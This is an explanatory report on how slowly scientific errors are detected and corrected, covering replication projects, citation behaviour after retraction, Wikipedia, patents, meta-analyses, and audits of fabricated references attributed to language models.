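Journals rarely look for related errors unless someone prompts them. *Ten Years later* (2023) followed 300 publications by a research group with known misconduct and many retractions. Critics had raised concerns about 292 of them between 2013 and 2020. By April 2023, no publisher or university had assessed 91 of the papers, and publishers had assessed only three without prompting. Thirty-two journals had published two or more of the group's papers, and none of them checked the others unprompted after receiving a complaint about one. Universities had decided that 84 papers needed no action, but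 publishers retracted 58 of those anyway.

The outcome can also depend on which editor receives the complaint. Researchers from Australia and France wrote to 13 journals about 31 genetics papers whose experiments used the same wrongly identified reagent. They thought the mix-up would almost certainly invalidate any experiment that used the reagent. Times Higher Education's *Journals fail to take action over ‘fatally flawed’ experiments* reports that 14 of the papers were retracted, seven were corrected and five received an expression of concern.

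### Testing claims nobody has complained about

Image checks can find visible faults, but not a false conclusion drawn honestly from an unlucky sample. The most direct way to expose that kind of error is to collect new data, which three large projects have done for samples of published claims.

In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, which usually means results that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the replications had significant results, and the average effect across all the replications was half as large as in the original studies.

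The cancer biology project shows how much work replication takes. It set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but managed only 50 experiments from 23 papers (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). Only four of the 193 experiments had publicly accessible data for working out how large the replication should be. The completed experiments tested 158 effects, 136 of which the original papers had reported as positive (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*). The New York Times (2026) reported that fewer than half of the results held up. The team could not repeat experiments whose methods they couldn't reconstruct, so the sample may favour better-documented work.

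SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) is a much larger project. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded it and 865 researchers took part, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018.

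*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. Teams had started work on 198 papers, out of 1,500 that were eligible. A replication counted as successful if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. 49.3% of the papers replicated, with a margin of error of five to six percentage points. Some papers contributed several claims, and 55.1% of all the claims replicated. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

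Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure comes from only 13 papers and the differences between fields could be due to chance. The choice of papers is a bigger worry, because SCORE drew the 1,500 papers at random but teams then took on the studies they had the money and skills to repeat. As a result, psychology supplied 35% of the finished replications but only 25% of the eligible papers. Nobody knows whether studies that are expensive to repeat are more or less reliable.

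### Why a failed replication does not prove the original false

A replication can miss a real effect. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the original claims are true and the replications have power $p$. False claims will also pass about 2.5% of the time, when chance produces a significant result in the expected direction. The expected replication rate $r$ is then

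$$r = \pi p + 0.025(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{r-0.025}{p-0.025}$$

SCORE's median power was 99.6%. With $r = 0.493$, that gives $\pi = 0.48$, so about half the claims would be true. But the power figure assumes the effect is as large as the original paper reported, and published effects tend to be too large because significant results are easier to publish. A typical SCORE replication had 545 observations. If the true correlation were only 0.10, a study of that size would detect it about 65% of the time, and the same formula would give $\pi = 0.75$, meaning 75% of the claims would be true.

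The same calculation applies to the psychology project. *P in the right place* estimates that about 89 of the 97 significant results should have replicated if the original effects were true and accurately measured, but only 36% did. The shortfall is far too large to be due to chance, and could come from false claims, exaggerated ones or both. Ingre and Nilsonne (2018), in *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*, used Bayes' theorem to estimate that 41–62% of the positive findings in that literature were true, which is higher than the replication rate.

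Whether a replication succeeds also depends on how researchers define success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures to the SCORE results and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. For example, an original study might have 206 observations and a correlation of 0.25, and its replication 545 observations and a correlation of 0.10, which are the SCORE medians. The replication is statistically significant, so it succeeds by the usual measure. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes the original 0.25, so it fails the strictest measure. Pooling the two studies gives a clearly significant correlation of about 0.14, so the claim passes by that measure. All three results are correct because the measures test different things. Someone deciding whether an effect exists can accept the claim, but someone who needs to know whether the effect is big enough to justify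 a policy should treat the original figure as wrong.

Changed conditions are harder to quantify. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or, in another country, the local leader, and each choice would test a slightly different claim. After the 2015 psychology results, critics argued that many such differences, known as hidden moderators, had made the replications ineffective. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project* notes that the American Psychological Association and editorials with titles such as "Psychology is not in crisis" made this argument.

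The replicators accept that this can happen and have tried to limit it. The SCORE teams used original materials where they could get them, had their plans reviewed and registered them before starting, and recorded every known difference from the original study. They still say that one failed replication doesn't justify concluding that the original was wrong.

SCORE's own results give some support to each side. Replications that collected new data succeeded 47.8% of the time, and those that used existing datasets succeeded 51.4% of the time. If badly run experiments were the main cause of failure, replications that ran no experiment should have done much better. But for 16 of the 164 papers, the replication found a significant result that contradicted the original pattern. Chance would produce about four such results even if every original claim were false. Most of the 16 probably reflect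 a real difference between the studies, or an original that had the direction wrong. And if an effect does disappear with a new group of people or a few years later, a paper that presented it as general claimed too much, even if its data were sound.

A successful replication doesn't prove a finding correct either, since both studies may share a faulty measure or a confounder. Some of the 49% of papers that replicated may still be wrong about what their results mean.

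Despite this doubt, journals clearly retract very few false findings. Suppose only one in ten of SCORE's failures reflects a false claim. About 5% of papers would then contain one. Journals retracted 0.12% of all papers in 2021, so at that rate they would be retracting at most one in forty of the papers with false claims. Much of that gap is deliberate, because the medical editors' guidance doesn't call for a notice when later research overturns a finding. This estimate doesn't cover whether readers stop citing the original paper after that happens.

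### Checking the original data

SCORE also tried to reproduce papers from their original data. A failed reproduction can expose mistakes that medical editors do regard as errors, such as coding slips or miscopied numbers. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers. They counted a result as approximately reproduced if the new figures were within 15% of the published ones and any p-value, a measure of statistical significance, was within 0.05 of the original.

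Only 24% of the 600 papers had data available, so outsiders couldn't check the original data for the rest. Of the 143 papers that the team could test, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately, the Center for Open Science reports. With the original data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, but only 38% did when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Many of the failures may therefore come from missing information rather than mistakes in the paper.

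Robustness checks use the same data but allow a different analysis. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies, using whatever method they considered suitable. Their results were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 34% of reanalyses and within 0.2 in 57%. Analysts reached the same conclusion as the original paper in 74% of cases, found no effect or an unclear one in 24%, and reported the opposite effect in 2%.

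A different conclusion in this test shows that the published result was less certain than the paper suggested. It doesn't show that anybody made an error, because the original analysis may be as defensible as the new one. It is another reason to be cautious about failed replications, since a replication usually relies on one analysis too.

These rates can't be multiplied or averaged into a single error rate. SCORE found that reproducibility, robustness and replicability are only weakly related, so a paper's claim may fail with new data even if its numbers reproduce perfectly.

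### How late and how rarely replications arrive

SCORE published its results in April 2026 on papers from 2009 to 2018, so its verdicts came roughly 8 to 17 years after the claims. The project started in 2019 and accounts for seven of those years. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* (Errington, Iorns and colleagues, 2014) sets out the plan for the cancer biology project, which covered papers from 2010 to 2012. That project's main results appeared in December 2021, about 9 to 11 years after the papers. For claims that nobody had challenged before, these delays are detection times. A journal that wanted to issue a notice would begin its own investigation only after that.

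Most claims are never retested. Errington and colleagues wrote in the 2014 plan that researchers rarely perform or publish direct replications. No reliable figure exists for the fraction of all claims that anyone has replicated, but the available counts are very small. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines*, a review of articles from 2018 and 2019, covered 177 studies that somebody had retested, some with new data and others by reanalysis. By the testers' own definitions, 53.7% held up. Scientists produce more than 10 million studies and other publications a year, according to The New York Times, so even a project of SCORE's size can replicate only a tiny fraction of one year's output.

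Researchers have little reason to replicate published studies, because replication takes time and money that they could spend on their own work, and journals often reject the results. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated a published AI study and could not match its results. The New York Times reports that a journal rejected her paper for lack of novelty. Evidence of an error can therefore exist for years without a public report that anyone could act on.

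### Predicting which claims will fail

If people could predict which claims would fail to replicate, they could spend scarce replication money on the doubtful ones. SCORE tested two ways of getting these predictions. In repliCATS, groups held structured discussions of each claim before estimating its chances of replicating, while participants in Replication Markets traded on the outcome, as in a betting market. The best-performing scoring methods were right 76% of the time for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, compared with about 50% for guessing.

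Forecasts are accurate enough to set priorities for replication. Suppose 500 of 1,000 claims would fail a replication, and forecasters are right about 77% of those and 77% of the rest. They would flag 500 claims as likely to fail, of which 385 would fail and 115 would replicate. Testing only flagged claims would therefore find about one and a half times as many failures as testing the same number at random. But an editor who put a warning on every flagged paper would be wrong about nearly a quarter of them.

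SCORE's original purpose was to automate such forecasts and give each paper something like a credit score. Three teams built systems for this, including a betting market in which the traders were software bots, but none was consistently effective. Brian Nosek, one of the project's leaders, told The New York Times that AI was picking up some signal but would have to get much more accurate before anyone could use it on its own. The three systems were built for a programme that began in 2019, so their results are weak evidence about how well the general-purpose models of late 2026 would do.

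## Checking whether a correction changes what people cite and use

Researchers usually estimate the uptake of a correction from citations, because no database records when everyone stopped relying on an error. Citations are public and dated, but they are only indirect evidence that someone believed the claim.

### Why counting citations is not enough

Most papers gain citations for a few years and then lose them, whether or not anyone finds a fault, so comparing a paper's citations before and after retraction says little. Researchers therefore compare retracted papers with similar papers that journals did not retract, often from the same journal and year. If $R$ is the yearly citations of the retracted papers and $C$ those of the matched papers, the effect of retraction is

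$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{after}} / R_{\text{before}}}{C_{\text{after}} / C_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose citations of a retracted paper fall from 20 a year to 6, while those of its matched papers fall from 20 to 15. The raw fall is 70%, but the reduction due to retraction is 1 − 0.30/0.75, or 60%. A younger paper might go from 5 citations a year to 8 after retraction, while its matched papers go from 5 to 20. The reduction is again 60%, although the raw count alone would make it look as if retraction had increased citations.

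Some citations that appear after a retraction come from papers submitted before it. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) cites a median of 224 days from submission to publication at medical journals, with a maximum of 1,034 days. An article submitted before a retraction can therefore appear nearly three years after it. Hsiao and Schneider excluded citations made in the calendar year of the retraction, which removes many of these cases but not all.

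Other citations are warnings. One study counted 502 citations of Wakefield's MMR paper between 2011 and 2018, after *The Lancet* had fully retracted it, and 360 of them mentioned the retraction. Counting all 502 as failures would greatly overstate the problem, so someone has to read each article to see how it uses the claim.

Reading the citations still misses people who pick up the claim second-hand. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study of one retracted paper. The study found 35 later articles that described the paper's methods or results. Another 161 articles cited those 35, and 23 of the 161 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it.

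### Citations after a retraction

The best-known comparison with matched papers is by Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*. They studied biomedical papers retracted between 1972 and 2006 (677 papers, according to The Scholarly Kitchen, 2012). Clancy explains that they compared each one with the papers published immediately before and after it in the same journal. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2012) reports that citations of the retracted papers fell by more than 60% relative to these neighbours. The fall was immediate and lasted for years. A 2022 study by Kühberger and colleagues, cited in *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025), also found a reduction of about 60%.

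Authors who cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider extracted 13,252 sentences and table entries that cited retracted papers after the year of retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Most of those 722 cited the paper as related work or as an example of bad science. Authors also cited retracted papers in much the same parts of their articles as before the retraction. The share of articles that warn readers may be higher than 5.4%, because an article that cites the paper in four sentences may mention the retraction in only one. But an earlier study that counted citations rather than sentences found a similar share, 4.15%.

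The rate is much higher for notorious papers, as these results from Hsiao and Schneider's own study and their review of earlier ones show:

| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Share mentioning the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 54 radiology papers | 559 | 1.1% |
| 81 dentistry papers | 685 | 5.4% |
| PubMed papers in all fields | 13,252 passages | 5.4% |
| 46 psychology papers | 131 | 16.0% |
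| 20 papers by Scott Reuben, an anaesthetist convicted of fraud | 267 | 25.8% |
| Two COVID-19 papers | 200 | 47.5% |
| Wakefield's paper, 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% |

The two main results come from different samples, so they can be combined only roughly. Retraction prevents about 60 of every 100 citations a paper would otherwise have received. Of the remaining 40, about two mention the retraction, so people who read the other 38 get no warning from them.

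Some of those 38 may be harmless, such as a passing mention in a list of earlier work. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined citations published a year or more after retraction. Of the 24 it could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results, but 24 citations are too few to give a reliable rate. The same study drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a public index of research. Of those 397, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The median paper received one such citation, while a single paper received 637 of the 2,210.

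People who work outside a paper's field are more likely to cite it after retraction. Woo and Walsh, in *On the shoulders of fallen giants* (2024), used a language-processing model to measure how far each citing article was from the retracted paper's field. The link between this distance and citing after retraction was much stronger when the retracted paper had appeared in a high-status journal. Woo and Walsh suggest that researchers outside their own field trust the journal's name and may cite a paper without reading it closely.

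Woo and Walsh also found that 38% to 44% of all citations to retracted papers came after the retraction. This is consistent with a 60% reduction. For example, if a paper is cited ten times a year for two years before retraction and four times a year for the four years after, it has 20 citations before and 16 after, so 44% come after. The share depends heavily on how long after the retraction researchers keep counting citations.

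A 2026 preprint found that retractions and other notices had almost no effect on citations. Hugo Studd and colleagues, including Andrew Grey, followed 172 clinical trial papers by Zatollah Asemi, an Iranian nutrition researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds*. Citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined similarly whether or not the paper had a notice, The Scientist reports. The notices came an average of five years after publication, when many of the papers were near or past their peak. In Furman and colleagues' sample, the average retraction came in less than two years. The preprint also grouped retractions with expressions of concern and covered only one author's work, so it is better evidence about late and mixed notices than about retraction in general.

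A retraction can also make people doubt sound work. Azoulay and colleagues followed about 60,000 papers on topics close to those of 1,104 retracted papers, and found that citations to the related papers fell by an average of 6% relative to controls. Each retracted paper had roughly 54 related papers, so their combined loss was equivalent to about three papers losing all their citations, while the retracted paper itself lost about 60% of its citations. The true gap is probably smaller, because this comparison counts all papers equally and retracted papers tend to be highly cited.

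Some of this caution is reasonable, since neighbouring papers may share the faulty method. Retractions for plagiarism or a publisher's mistake, which cast no doubt on the findings, had no broad effect on the neighbours. But among retractions that completely invalidated the results, neighbours lost many more citations after fraud than after honest error. Company scientists also reacted much less than academics. Azoulay and colleagues take both patterns as signs that some academics were avoiding the topic to protect their reputations.

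### Citations after a failed replication

A failed replication reduces citations far less than a retraction does. Von Hippel's *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* covers 98 articles from 2008 that the Open Science Collaboration's psychology project retested. Articles whose findings failed to replicate lost only 5% to 9% of their citations compared with those whose findings replicated, and the loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication.

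Clark and colleagues found a clearer effect in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023). They tracked 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that citations fell by an average of 14% over a 14-year period after publication, with the decline growing over time.

The two results are closer than they look. If an estimated fall of 9% can't be distinguished from zero, its margin of error is at least about nine percentage points, so a true fall of 14% would also fit von Hippel's data. His sample was less than half the size of Clark and colleagues', and all its replications appeared in 2015, leaving only a few years for an effect to build up.

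They also measured different things. Von Hippel compared citations of papers that failed to replicate with citations of papers that replicated, so any change that both outcomes cause cancels out. Clark and colleagues looked for a change in the citation history of papers that had failed to replicate. How the replications were published may matter too. The 2015 project reported its 100 results in a single article, which a researcher looking up one of the original papers could easily miss. A separate article about one failed replication is easier to connect to the original.

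In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke and colleagues examined four famous findings that were strongly contradicted when many laboratories jointly repeated the original study. Favourable citations of the originals generally fell a little and unfavourable ones rose a little, so a count of total citations would have missed part of the change. Most articles that cited the original did not cite the replication. Among those that cited both and still favoured the original, about half explicitly defended it.

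Those defences are a legitimate response, because a replication can fail even when the original effect is real. A failed replication therefore shouldn't reduce citations as much as a retraction does. But when authors don't mention the contrary result, their readers can't judge which study to believe. These omissions are the more worrying finding in von Hippel's and Hardwicke's work, whether citations fell by 5% or 14%.

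Josefina Weinerova of Birkbeck, University of London, and her colleagues are running a much larger study, using a library of more than 1,000 replications from many fields. They use matched papers to predict how many citations each original paper would have received if its replication had not failed, and compare that with the actual number. In a 2026 conference abstract, Weinerova announces preliminary results but gives no figures. The team will also test whether the effect depends on the journal's rank or on free access to the paper.

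### How news of a retraction spreads

People may keep relying on a withdrawn claim out of stubbornness, but LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor use a computer model in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (2021) to show that false beliefs can survive without it. Each person in the model either has never heard a false claim, believes it, or knows that it has been retracted. In every round, the program picks one person at random and pairs them with one of their contacts. A believer always passes the claim to a contact who has never heard it. Someone who knows about the retraction tells only believers, on the assumption that people rarely discuss a paper's withdrawal with someone who has never heard of the paper.

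The retraction therefore starts at a disadvantage. Take a group of $N$ people who can all meet, with $U$ who have not heard the claim, $F$ who believe it and $K$ who know about the retraction. The chances that each piece of news gains one person in a given round are

$$P(\text{claim}) = \frac{2FU}{N(N-1)}, \qquad P(\text{retraction}) = \frac{2FK}{N(N-1)}$$

In a group of 100 people where one believes the claim and one knows about the retraction, the claim has a 1.98% chance of spreading in the first round and the retraction has a 0.02% chance. If the other 99 people already believe the claim, the retraction's chance rises to 2%.

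In the model, nobody is biased, and everyone who hears of the retraction accepts it. If everyone keeps sharing what they know, the retraction eventually reaches every believer. But if people share a piece of news for only a limited time, as they usually do in real life, some believers never meet anyone who is still talking about the retraction, and they hold the false belief permanently.

The model's most surprising prediction is that a later retraction can leave fewer permanent believers. In a group of 100 people who each share news for 200 rounds, longer delays had this effect because more people had a reason to discuss the retraction when it arrived.

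Journals still have reason to retract quickly. In the version where people never stop sharing, delay generally increased both the number of people who ever believed the claim and the average time they believed it. Doctors and patients can act on a false claim during that time, and the model doesn't include the resulting harm. It also leaves out journals and search engines, which can notify many people at once and keep doing so. LaCroix and colleagues argue that with such a source added, the false belief would die out, as in the first result. They suggest that search engines show the retraction alongside the paper and that journals check the reference lists of new articles for retracted work.

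Retractions in the model also worked best when they came from the source of the original claim, because they could spread through the same contacts. When the population was sharply divided into two groups, a retraction was less effective if it began in a different group from the claim. This could help explain why failed replications have so little effect, since they usually come from another team and often appear in another journal.

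In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) tested the related prediction that widely known findings should lose more citations after retraction, because news of the retraction is relevant to more people. They matched 5,256 retracted papers with unretracted ones from the same journal, year and discipline that had the same number of citations at the time of retraction, then counted citations over the next five years. O'Connor also worked on the model.

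Highly cited papers lost more citations after retraction, partly because they had more to lose. Proportional loss is a fairer test, and it gave weaker results. Papers with more than 30 earlier citations lost a larger share than those with one to eight, but the group in between did not differ significantly from either. Retractions of highly cited papers also received more online attention. The time from publication to retraction had no significant effect on that attention, so the study doesn't support delaying retractions.

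News coverage may even increase citations of retracted papers. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* reports that citations rose more after retraction for papers with many news mentions than for papers with none. It suggests that many researchers had seen the coverage of the original claim but not the retraction notice. The study compared groups of retracted papers with each other, so widely reported papers may have gained some of those citations anyway.

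### Wikipedia and patents

Wikipedia keeps every past version of its pages, so researchers can date the removal of an error directly instead of inferring it from citations. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers on 900 English-language pages. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction. They added another 20% after the retraction without a warning in the text, and the remaining 28% with the retraction mentioned from the start.

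That left 845 citations in need of repair. By October 2024 editors had removed 464 and added a warning to 103, while 278 (33%) were unchanged. The median repair time was 3.68 years, counted from the retraction or from the day an editor added the citation, whichever came later. Shi and colleagues' estimate allows for the unrepaired cases but leaves out 83 citations that editors had repaired before the retraction. Including those would shorten the median, because their repair times are negative.

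Wikipedia citations took longest to repair in the life sciences and health sciences, where errors could do most harm to health. The median was more than seven years in the life sciences and about five in the health sciences, compared with 228 days in the physical sciences. Pages with more editors were not repaired faster. Citations of highly cited papers took longer to repair, perhaps because volunteers hesitate to challenge a respected source. In the academic literature, by contrast, Memon and colleagues found the larger effect for highly cited papers.

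An automatic program called RetractionBot adds a notice to a page's reference list when one of its sources has been retracted. Shi and colleagues didn't count this notice as a repair, because many readers never look at the references. But after the bot flagged a citation, the rate at which editors removed it or added a warning in the text was 2.34 times as high. A citation has to remain on the page long enough for the bot to reach it, so a simple comparison would make flagged citations look slow to repair. To avoid this, the researchers treated each citation as unflagged until the day the bot marked it. Flagging had the strongest association with repair speed of any factor in the study, but the researchers didn't assign flags at random, so they can't prove that the bot caused the faster repairs. The bot is the kind of persistent messenger that LaCroix and colleagues recommended.

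Citations of retracted papers are a much smaller problem in patents. Retraction Watch describes an analysis of more than 13 million US patents, of which 136,162 cited scientific papers. Of these, 401, or 0.3%, cited a retracted paper. In 92 cases the paper was retracted while the patent was being examined, and in 114 it was retracted after the patent was granted. The other 195 patents apparently cited papers that had been retracted before the application was filed, so a search of a retraction database could have caught them. Patents often cite papers as background, so these figures don't show how many inventions depend on a false result.

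### Meta-analyses and medical guidelines

A retracted trial can continue to affect patients through a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of several trials. Retracting the trial doesn't remove its numbers from the pooled result. Somebody has to redo the calculation without the trial, then check any treatment guideline that used the original result.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, did this on a large scale for *The BMJ*. They found 1,330 retracted trials and 847 systematic reviews, which gather all the evidence on a question, that had pooled data from them. About a quarter of the trials had entered at least one review. The team first reproduced 3,902 of the original meta-analyses exactly and then recalculated them without the retracted trials:

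| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect pointed the other way | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both of these happened | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

Most conclusions therefore survived, but meta-analyses of only a few trials were much more likely to change. Removing a sound trial from a small meta-analysis can also change the result, so the changes in the table don't all measure the size of an error. In about 5% of the 4,095 affected meta-analyses the team identified, every trial had been retracted.

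Xu and colleagues then searched for guidelines that cited any of the 68 reviews with the most serious changes, and found 157. Not all of them necessarily gave wrong advice, because a guideline can cite a review without using the result that changed. For example, one of the reviews compared droperidol and granisetron, two drugs against nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, patients on droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea than patients on granisetron, but in the three unretracted trials the difference disappeared. A 2014 guideline cited the review but didn't use this result. But it also cited meta-analyses as proof that such drugs were safe, and journals have retracted all eight trials that the review used to compare dizziness on droperidol and on placebo.

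Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38%) came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. Some of these reviews may have been in press when the notice appeared, but checking the reference list just before publication would have found the problem in many of them. The share was lower in prominent journals. The French research centre CRESS describes a study of 50 affected reviews in 25 leading general medical journals, and 26% of those reviews appeared after the retraction.

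The other 62% of Xu and colleagues' reviews were published before the retraction, so no check before publication could have helped them. Somebody has to go back to a finished review to correct it, and this rarely happens. *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?* quotes Avenell and colleagues' study of trial reports affected by misconduct. They identified 68 reviews, guidelines and later trials that cited these reports, and judged that removing the reports would probably change the findings of 13 reviews or guidelines. By 2018 only one of the 68, a systematic review, appeared to have been reassessed, and it was corrected as a result.

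Cochrane, whose more than 9,500 reviews inform medical guidelines, has started to automate that work. It first used the Retraction Watch Database to flag retracted studies in its register of trials, and now uses the same data to find published reviews that include them, according to Retraction Watch. It has found dozens of these reviews and is checking whether their results still hold.

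## Tracing how AI systems create and repeat errors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn patterns from huge collections of text and use them to write new text. They can add new errors to the literature, such as references to papers that don't exist, and they can repeat old errors that a journal or a government has already corrected. Somebody still has to detect a new error and decide what to do about it, while an old error has been through both steps and needs only uptake of the correction.

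### References to papers that don't exist

Anyone can expose a fabricated reference by searching for its title, so detection should be quick. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reports an audit of 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Of their 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, a number assigned to a single indexed paper. Software compared the title in each of these references with the title filed under its number. A language model then set aside mismatches that looked like abbreviations or slips, and the team counted a reference as fabricated only if its title appeared in none of four databases, including Google Scholar.

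Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The rate was about six times as high in 2025, at one in 458, and reached one in 277 in early 2026.

Three reviewers checked 500 of the results and put the precision at 91%, so about one in eleven of the 4,046 may not be fabricated. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the audit missed, but the number is probably large, because an invented paper has no PubMed identifier of its own. The audit could catch one only if a person or a publisher's software had attached a different paper's identifier.

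Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided judging references one by one. They took 111 million references from four large collections of papers and measured the share whose titles matched nothing in the main databases. Some real works never match, because a title is garbled or no database lists the source. But that share was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then rose. In simplified form, their estimate for a given month is

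$$\text{fabricated references} \approx (u_t - u_0) \times N_t$$

where $u_t$ is the unmatched share in that month, $u_0$ the share before language models came into wide use, and $N_t$ the number of references. Suppose 1.0% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% have none now. A month with 100,000 references then contains about 400 fabricated ones, although the method can't tell which of the 1,400 unmatched references they are.

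| Collection | Excess unmatched share, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trend continued to December and estimated 146,932 fabricated references for the whole year.

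Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about twenty times the one in the *Lancet* letter. In that letter, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.013% of the references they could check. Invented papers without an identifier probably account for much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues call their figure a likely lower bound, but their method would also count any other change since 2022 that made real works harder to match, such as more citations of papers too new for the databases. The true rate may lie between the two.

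Smaller studies that relied more on manual checking show the same rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology and found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) found no fabricated references in the 2021 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences and 38 in the 2025 proceedings, across 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers disclosed using it for references.

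None of these counts proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. Paper mills and changes in which journals PubMed indexes may have contributed to the rise, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). But the timing of the rise is consistent with language models contributing to it, and Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more fabricated references.

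### How fabricated references get past the checks

Most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references among dozens of real ones, so a reviewer who looks up a few entries will usually miss them. Authors often don't check their references. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they pasted in ready-formatted references without checking them.

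arXiv moderators screen submissions but don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. The rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references, probably because such references often accompany other faults, but an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv still passed moderation. To test peer review, the team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

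These two rates cannot be multiplied to estimate that 67% of fabricated references survive both moderation and peer review, because they describe different groups of papers. The arXiv rate of 78.8% comes from physics, mathematics and computing, and covers references in all submissions, including papers the moderators turned away. The bioRxiv rate of 85.3% comes from biology and covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it leaves out any fabricated references that disappeared because journals rejected the whole paper. Calculating a combined rate would require following one set of manuscripts from submission to a preprint server through to publication.

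Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit at the time it was done, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

Right truncation badly distorts this figure. If the audited papers were spread evenly over the period, about three-quarters of the affected ones appeared in 2025 or later, so most had been in print for little more than a year at the longest. For many of them, the audit was probably also the first report of the problem. The 98.4% is therefore better evidence that errors are detected slowly than that editors respond slowly, and for most of these papers the editors' decision time started only in 2026.

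Editors also disagree about whether to retract or correct papers with fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a fabricated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, would retract a paper only if the fabricated references support its conclusions, and otherwise correct it, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). As an example of a paper to retract, he cited one with 18 fabricated references out of 30. But 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, so under his rule most cases would end in a small correction, which the Retraction Watch Database rarely records.

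Checking references before publication avoids that argument. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the organisers of ACL 2026, a language-technology conference, found references to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers during their final checks. Such checks still need people. Of the five automatic reference checkers that Badalova and Mayr tried, the one that caught the most problem references (32 of 33) also flagged 36 of 71 sound ones.

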